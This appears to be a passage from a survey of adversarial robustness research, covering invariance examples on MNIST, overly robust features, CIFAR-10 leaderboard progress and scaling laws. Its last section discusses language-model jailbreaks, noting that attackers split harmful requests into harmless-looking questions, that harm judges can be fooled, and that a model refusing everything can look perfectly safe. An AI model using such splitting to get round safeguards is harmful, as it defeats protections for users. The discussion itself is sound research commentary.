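One objection is that these tests only restate the definition of robustness. If a network gives the same answer throughout the region, and the attacker picks images in the region that people relabel, the network must get them wrong. The PGD-trained network agreed with people on none of the 21 relabelled images at ε = 0.3, as expected of a network with 92% accuracy under PGD at that ε.

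The objection doesn't apply to networks that are not robust at that budget. For each classifier, the table shows accuracy under attack with the original labels, then how often it agrees with people on the 21 or 37 relabelled images.

| Classifier | Under attack, 0.3 | Agreement, 0.3 | Under attack, 0.4 | Agreement, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |
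| PGD, ℓ2 2 | 1% | 5% | 0% | 19% |
| Sparse Fourier (an ℓ0 defence) | 8% | 19% | 0% | 27% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% | 0% | 18% |
| Binary ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |

At ε = 0.4, the PGD-trained network has almost no robustness, so it need not give the original label. It still agreed with people on only 6 of the 37 relabelled images, while the undefended network agreed on 19. The ℓ2-trained network, the sparse classifier and ABS also agreed with people less often than the undefended network, although attacks within either ℓ∞ budget fooled them on nearly every digit.

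These classifiers differ in design, and the undefended one is much deeper. Tramèr and colleagues therefore trained a series of networks with the MIT architecture, using PGD budgets from 0 to 0.4. The networks agreed with people less often on the relabelled images as the training budget rose. Those trained at 0.1 and 0.2 were not robust at ε = 0.3, where their accuracy under PGD was 0% and 6%. Even so, the network trained at 0.2 did worse than an undefended one on invariance examples at 0.3 and above, and Tramèr and colleagues report the same for networks robust only to changes below 0.1.

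So the failure is more than a matter of definition. Low accuracy under attack shows that some change within the budget fools the network, but not how the network responds as one digit gradually turns into another. On these images, adversarially trained networks seem to switch to the new label later than people do.

The pixel thresholds in the MIT network's first layer are a possible mechanism, because they remove a new stroke of 0.3 on blank background. A network trained at 0.2 might have a cut-off near 0.2, which would reduce the new stroke from 0.3 to 0.1 and the fading one from 0.7 to 0.5. The new stroke would then be only a fifth as strong as the fading one, compared with 43% in the image. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation, but Jacobsen and colleagues showed the same effect clearly with binarization. They made pairs of images that people read as different digits, such as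 a 1 and a 4, but that became identical once every pixel was rounded to black or white, so no later layer could tell them apart.

The comparison with undefended networks is weaker than it looks in the table. The 33% at ε = 0.3 is 7 images out of 21. The PGD-trained network got all seven wrong and got no image right that the undefended network got wrong. A split this uneven would happen by chance about once in 64 comparisons. In the 2019 paper, however, the undefended baseline agreed with people on none of the relabelled ℓ∞ images, so it was no better than the PGD-trained network. On the ℓ0 images it agreed with people 54% of the time, slightly less than the ℓ∞-trained network (56%) and ABS (58%). The 2020 paper reports 80% for its own undefended network on the ℓ0 images and the same scores as the 2019 paper for the other two.

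So how much worse robust networks look depends on which undefended network they are compared with. The series of MIT networks is better evidence because only the training budget varies. A later replication by Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, supports it. They trained the MIT architecture with and without PGD and tested it on the 100 handmade images that Tramèr's group had released. Agreement with people was 80.0% without PGD training and 57.9% with it.

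### Overly robust features

The MNIST networks classify at least 98% of unaltered digits correctly, although robustness to changes that alter a digit's meaning might be expected to reduce ordinary accuracy. The distance between digits with different labels helps explain why. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured this distance in the ℓ∞ norm. The closest two training digits with different labels were 0.737 apart, and no test digit was closer than 0.812 to a training digit with another label.

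Boxes that extend 0.3 in every direction from two such digits don't overlap, so a classifier can give a constant answer within each box. Yang and colleagues prove that whenever classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust to changes of up to r. They conclude that robustness and accuracy need not conflict.

This is compatible with the ceiling of 79%. The proof concerns images in the dataset, while the relabelled digits lie in the gaps between those images. A faint grey stroke joining the ends of a 3 changes what people see, but MNIST digits are nearly black and white, centred and tidy. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinitely large dataset of this kind might contain none of their altered digits. A classifier with 100% robust accuracy at 0.3 may therefore exist for MNIST and still misclassify many altered digits.

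Certified networks are also robust on new test digits, which fitting the training set alone would not explain. The data must therefore contain features that predict the label and resist large changes, but that don't match what people use to read a digit. Tramèr and colleagues call these overly robust features. One candidate is the number of pixels above one half. That count is probably a poor indicator of whether handwriting in general shows an 8, but it is fairly informative for MNIST 8s. Since most pixels are close to 0 or 1, changes of up to 0.4 can hardly alter it.

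They illustrate the idea with an artificial task. A hidden variable z is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature, x₁ = z/2, determines the label that people give. Another feature, x₂, is only loosely related to it:

$$x_2=\begin{cases}+z&\text{with probability }\tfrac12(1+1/k)\\-z&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

There are also many weak features, like those in Tramèr and Boneh's artificial problem. Across the full range of possible inputs, k is large. With k = 100, for example, x₂ matches the label only 50.5% of the time. But the makers of a dataset remove odd examples, which strengthens accidental links between features and labels. In the model, this lowers k to just above 1. With k = 1.1, x₂ matches the label 95.5% of the time.

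A classifier that uses only x₂ then has about 95% accuracy, and no ℓ∞ change below 1 can alter its prediction, because x₂, which is +1 or −1, would have to change sign. But moving x₁ by slightly more than 0.5 changes the true label. At a budget of 0.99, the classifier's robust accuracy is still about 95%, yet an attacker can always find an image for which its label differs from the one people would give. Training for robustness at that budget rewards a classifier for using x₂ and penalises it for using x₁, the one feature that people use.

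The model includes overly robust features by assumption, so it shows only that such features could produce the result. The certified network is stronger evidence that they exist, because its predictions on new test digits stay the same at a perturbation budget large enough to change the labels people give.

### Adding the missing variation

If the cause is a dataset with too little variation, adding variation should help. In the artificial task, randomising x₂ and the weak features leaves only x₁ to learn from. Tramèr and colleagues tried a version of this on MNIST. For each training digit, they drew ten random rotations and shifts, ran 40 steps of PGD on each, and trained on the worst result.

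Robust accuracy against this combined attack fell as the noise budget grew. This drop is desirable because rotating and shifting digits brings different classes closer together, and at large budgets robust accuracy counts the original label as correct even for images that people read differently. Networks trained this way also agreed with people more often on the relabelled digits at 0.4, but those trained at large budgets still did worse than an undefended network. The training required ten times as many attack gradients per digit as ordinary PGD training.

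Rauter and colleagues trained on the relabelled digits directly. They generated 500 with the automated attack and asked ten people to label each one. The labels mattered a great deal. When they continued training an ordinary network with labels from the algorithm instead, its accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9%. With labels from people, the results were:

| Training | Unaltered digits | Under PGD, 0.3 | Agreement on handmade digits |
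|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| PGD | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| PGD, then relabelled digits | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on relabelled digits after PGD training undid much of the robustness, while training on relabelled digits and PGD examples together kept more of it. The network trained on both is the best choice if between 43% and 90% of attacked inputs are invariance examples. The PGD-trained network is better below that range, and the ordinarily trained network is better above it.

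The experiment is too small to show how far this can go. It used 100 images for each kind of attack, and the scores fluctuated during training. Earlier in training, the combined network reached 87% under PGD and 76% on the handmade digits, but picking that point required looking at the test results. The ordinary network's 99.9% is also surprisingly high for such a simple design, since the best result in the MNIST creators' table is 99.77%.

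### Budgets that follow the label

Other replies change the region in which a network has to keep its answer. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, point out that robust accuracy measures the stability of an answer and not its correctness, and that a perfect score under an ℓp budget may be undesirable. They measure a change δ by how far it moves an image towards another class:

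$$d(x,\delta)=\sup_{u}\ \frac{\max(\langle\delta,u\rangle,\,0)}{g(x,u)}$$

Here u ranges over the directions in which a large enough step changes the true label, ⟨δ, u⟩ is how far δ moves along u, and g(x, u) is the distance along u at which the label first changes. If the label first changes at a distance of 4 along u and δ moves the image 2 along u, then u contributes 2/4 = 0.5. A large change at right angles to every such direction scores 0.

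Any change that alters the label has a score of at least 1, because its direction is one of the u's and it reaches at least as far as the boundary. A limit just below 1 would therefore exclude every invariance example. Computing the exact score requires knowing the true label of every possible image, which is consistent with the lemma about aligned distances. The practical version estimates the dangerous directions from training images of other classes, much as the attack on MNIST uses a nearby digit to copy. Muthukumar and colleagues tested it on ImageNet photographs, where the changes with low scores included noise, blur and compression that are large in ℓp distance but do not change the label.

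Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, keep the ℓ∞ budget but stop requiring the original label everywhere inside it. In the later part of training, their method alternates between two kinds of altered image. The first kind comes from an attack that penalizes visible differences, and the network is trained to treat these images like the originals. The second comes from PGD at a large budget, which on a robust network tends to produce images that resemble another class. For these, the training target blends the network's answers on the original and on a more heavily altered copy, so its answer may partly change. They report better robustness than earlier methods on small colour photographs, at both the standard budget and twice that budget. No person labels the altered images during training, so if the network misclassifies one,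 that mistake becomes part of the target.

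## The same method on CIFAR-10

In the 2017 paper that reported the MNIST result, Mądry and colleagues also tried adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes such as birds, horses and trucks. They let the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. This is about 0.03 on the scale used for MNIST, roughly a tenth of the limit there. Even so, their strongest attack left the network with 45.8% accuracy, compared with 89.3% on MNIST.

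### The 2017 result

For CIFAR-10, the MIT group used a deep convolutional design called a residual network, with layers ten times wider than in the standard version. During training, they attacked each image with seven PGD steps of size 2.

| Attack | White-box | Transferred from a copy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | |
| FGSM | 56.1% | 67.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% | 64.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% | |
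| PGD, 30 steps, Carlini–Wagner loss | 46.8% | 78.7% |

With ordinary training, the same design classified 95.2% of unaltered photographs correctly. Adversarial training lowered that accuracy by 7.9 points, compared with 0.4 points on MNIST. PGD images made on an ordinarily trained network reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy only slightly, to 86.0%.

The white-box estimate has held up well. The RobustBench leaderboard lists the MIT network at 44.04% under AutoAttack, less than two points below the 2017 figure. (The listed network scores 87.14% on unaltered images, so it may be another trained copy.)

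Mądry and colleagues called the robustness of their CIFAR-10 network significant but "still far from satisfactory". They expected larger networks and more work in the same direction to improve it.

### Why photographs are harder

Thresholding removes most small changes to MNIST digits but works poorly on CIFAR-10, where each image has 3,072 colour values spread over the whole range. CIFAR-10 images also lack the uniform blank background of MNIST digits. A horse may stand in front of grass, a fence or the sky, and the attacker can alter all of it.

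Schmidt and colleagues found that robustness required extra training data in their model with continuous pixel values, so photographs probably need more examples than digits do. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, fewer than MNIST.

The 2017 results can't separate these causes, because the MIT group used a different network and budget for each dataset. Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021) ran a more controlled comparison in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*. They enlarged the MNIST digits to the CIFAR-10 format and trained three kinds of network on each dataset with the same settings. They trained 20 networks of each kind per dataset, in pairs that started from identical random weights.

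They then attacked every network with FGSM at nine budgets from 0 to 0.3. If f(ε) is the accuracy at budget ε, their robustness score is

$$R=\frac{1}{0.3\,f(0)}\int_0^{0.3} f(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

A score of 0.5 means that, averaged over the range of budgets, the network keeps half of its original accuracy. Dividing by f(0) stops a network from scoring well merely because it classifies unaltered images better. The average scores after training were:

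| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet (small convolutional network) | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| ResNet50 (deep residual network) | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 0.31 | 0.03 |

MNIST networks were far more robust in all three designs, so architecture can't explain the gap. To find out whether the images or the task mattered more, Kunhardt and colleagues blended each digit with a photograph in equal parts. They trained some networks to identify the digit in these images and others to identify the object. With ResNet50, the digit networks scored 0.30 and the object networks 0.08. Recognising objects robustly is evidently harder than recognising digits robustly, even when the pixel statistics match.

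The images also seem to matter, since putting a photograph behind the digits lowered ResNet50's score from 0.57 to 0.30. But blending also halves the digit's contrast. Relative to that contrast, a budget of 0.3 is as large as a budget of 0.6 would be on the original, so some of the drop comes from the lower contrast rather than the complexity of photographs.

All of these networks used standard training, and FGSM was the only attack. The experiment therefore measures how quickly undefended networks fail under a weak attack. It does not measure what adversarial training can achieve on each dataset.

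Certified training gives more direct evidence. The method of Zhang and colleagues certified 92.98% of MNIST digits at 0.3, but its RobustBench entry for CIFAR-10 has a certified accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255. That network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered photographs correctly. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so loose proofs explain very little of the low certified score.

### What raised the score

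In April 2026, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 was 73.71%, almost 30 points above the MIT network, which ranked 79th. Some of the entries in between show how the score rose. In the network names, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is the width relative to a standard network.

| Publication year | Network | Added training images | Robust accuracy |
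|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 (the MIT network) | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 44.04% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 53.08% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | Extra data | 59.53% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | Extra data | 65.87% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 70.69% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 73.71% |

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* reached 53.08%, the first nine-point gain, without using a larger network or more images. It introduced a training loss called TRADES, which also compares the network's outputs on the attacked and unaltered versions of each image and lets the trainer choose how much weight to give accuracy and robustness.

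More data helped about as much. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) has two WideResNet-70-16 entries, one at 57.14% without extra data and one at 65.87% with it. Later groups replaced the extra data with synthetic images, mainly from diffusion models.

Larger networks helped too, as the MIT group had expected. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) trained networks of three sizes with 100 million synthetic images. From the smallest network to the largest, robust accuracy was 58.50%, 63.38% and 66.10%.

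Some apparent gains were false. *MeanSparse* (2024) added a processing step to the current record network, which then scored 75.28% under AutoAttack. An attack that used a substitute gradient for the new step lowered the score to 73.10%, slightly below what the record network had scored without the step.

RobustBench has no MNIST track. It began in 2020 with leaderboards for CIFAR-10 alone and has since added CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The best CIFAR-100 score in April 2026 was 42.66%, much lower than the best on CIFAR-10, even though the network trained on 50 million synthetic images. It is equally hard to justify the perturbation budget as harmless on both sets of photographs.

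### A predicted plateau near 90%

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reported the record network in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They wanted to know whether more computation would eventually solve the CIFAR-10 problem, so they trained eight sizes of network, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images. They also compared seven versions of the synthetic data, made with different generators or settings, to measure the effect of image quality.

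They then fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict the loss from the size of the network and the amount of data. For perfect synthetic images, the main formula is

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{B}{D^{0.23}}+E,\qquad A=6.69,\ B=9.89,\ E=0.48$$

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and L is the TRADES loss on attacked test images. Larger networks shrink the first term and more images shrink the second, but neither affects E. A straight line converts the loss into accuracy under PGD:

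$$\text{accuracy}\approx 1.2575-0.7496\,L$$

If N and D grow without limit, L falls to 0.48 and the accuracy rises to about 90%.

Synthetic images are imperfect in practice, which changes the constants. With the best generators, E is about 0.565 and B is about 7.4. The record network has 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images (with some repeats), so its predicted loss is 0.059 + 0.074 + 0.565, or about 0.70, which corresponds to 73% accuracy. It scored 73.71% under AutoAttack, which usually gives an accuracy about one point lower than the PGD test used to fit the line. The prediction is good, given that the network is larger than any used in the fit.

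By the same numbers, there is little left to gain from size alone. With unlimited images of today's quality, the loss would still be about 0.56, giving a plateau near 84%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that even with unlimited perfect images, reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. Training the record network took a little over 10²¹ operations.

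Their formula implied that the previous record network was too large for its training data. A network less than a third of the size, trained on more images with the same computation, scored 71.59%, against the older network's 70.69%. So the MIT group's advice to train larger networks works only if the amount of data grows at roughly the same rate.

The plateau of 90% is less certain than the prediction for the record network because it lies far beyond the measured range and depends on the assumed formula. Another formula that fitted the training runs well gives E = 0.52, which corresponds to about 87% on the line. The limit applies to the recipe that Bartoldson and colleagues scaled up, and neither formula allows for a new training method. A change of loss has already raised the score by nine points without more data or a larger network.

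### Photographs that no longer show their class

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that part of the remaining error came from the attack itself, which might be changing what the photographs show. Under AutoAttack, the record network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 each labelled the attacked versions of these images and marked every label as high or low confidence. The three people later labelled the unaltered versions too.

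An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the images no longer showed their original class. These images made up 28% of the network's errors and 7.3% of the test set.

In 39% of the invalid images, or about 280, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network. For example, the attack had given a cat the features of a bird. The other invalid images showed no clear object. When people and the network made the same choice, the benchmark still marked the network wrong. The label-changing MNIST digits exposed the opposite failure, in which networks kept their original answer although people had changed theirs.

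The average person labelled about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images correctly. If people also correctly labelled every attacked image that the network got right, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues note that this closely matches the plateau in their scaling law, and attribute the remaining 10% to invalid images.

That match is probably partly luck. People labelled only about 89% of the unaltered versions correctly, roughly 25 points more than the altered ones, so around a third of their errors may come from photographs that are hard to read at this size anyway. The network had misclassified 632 of the 2,629 images before any attack. The raters also knew the dataset, came from one research group, and never labelled the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly.

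AutoAttack searched for images that fool the network, and any effect on people was incidental. An attack designed to change what people see might spoil many more photographs within the same budget, as editing by hand did for MNIST digits. So 90% may overestimate how well people would do under such an attack.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the benchmark. This raises the record network's score to 79.49% and the estimated human score to 96.46%. But they looked for invalid images only among the network's errors, so the correction could only raise its score. An attack on a different network would make different images invalid, so each new network would need its own human check.

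Despite these weaknesses, the 2024 study challenges the 2019 claim by Carlini and colleagues that the robustness gap between people and machines is "astonishingly large". They noted one exception, that some adversarial examples fool people who see them only briefly. The raters in the 2024 study could take their time and still misread many of the images. For the best CIFAR-10 network, the gap is perhaps 17 points, and part of the original gap came from how the benchmark counts errors.

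### Pixel budgets and language models

Bartoldson and colleagues see the slow progress on such a simple dataset as a warning about larger systems. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) go further in *Position*, arguing that attacks on language models are harder to define, search for and evaluate. Their main example is the jailbreak, a text that gets a model to produce harmful content despite its safeguards. A budget made sense for images because the right answer depends on the input, and replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog is not an interesting attack. Harmful output is unwanted whatever the input, so there is no original to stay close to and no natural limit on what the attacker may write. Text is also discrete, which makes gradients a poor guide. Rando and colleagues report that attacks written by people still beat automated ones.

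Attacks on language models are also harder to score. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an output is harmful, but many such judges count any answer other than a refusal as a success for the attacker, and an attacker may be able to fool the judge as well. A model that refuses every request looks perfectly safe, and no single test measures whether a language model is still useful. On MNIST, ordinary accuracy immediately revealed which small networks gave every image the same label. Unlike the MIT network, many leading language models also change without notice behind a company's interface, so nobody can repeat an attack on exactly the same system.

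Rando and colleagues discuss several objections: researchers may have dropped artificial limits because they are finally studying real threats, preventing a jailbreak may be simpler than classifying images because some outputs should never appear in any context, and newer models are harder to attack. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, and that fewer failures on average are weak evidence about the worst case. They accept that attacks on loosely defined problems help expose real dangers, but for scientific understanding they recommend narrow, formal problems like the pixel budget. The claim in their full title that the field "is not making any progress" is stronger than their evidence, most of which shows that progress is hard to measure. The CIFAR-10 record supports their case for narrow problems, because a fixed budget and public networks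 let researchers see robust accuracy rise from 44% to 74% and find out which gains were false.
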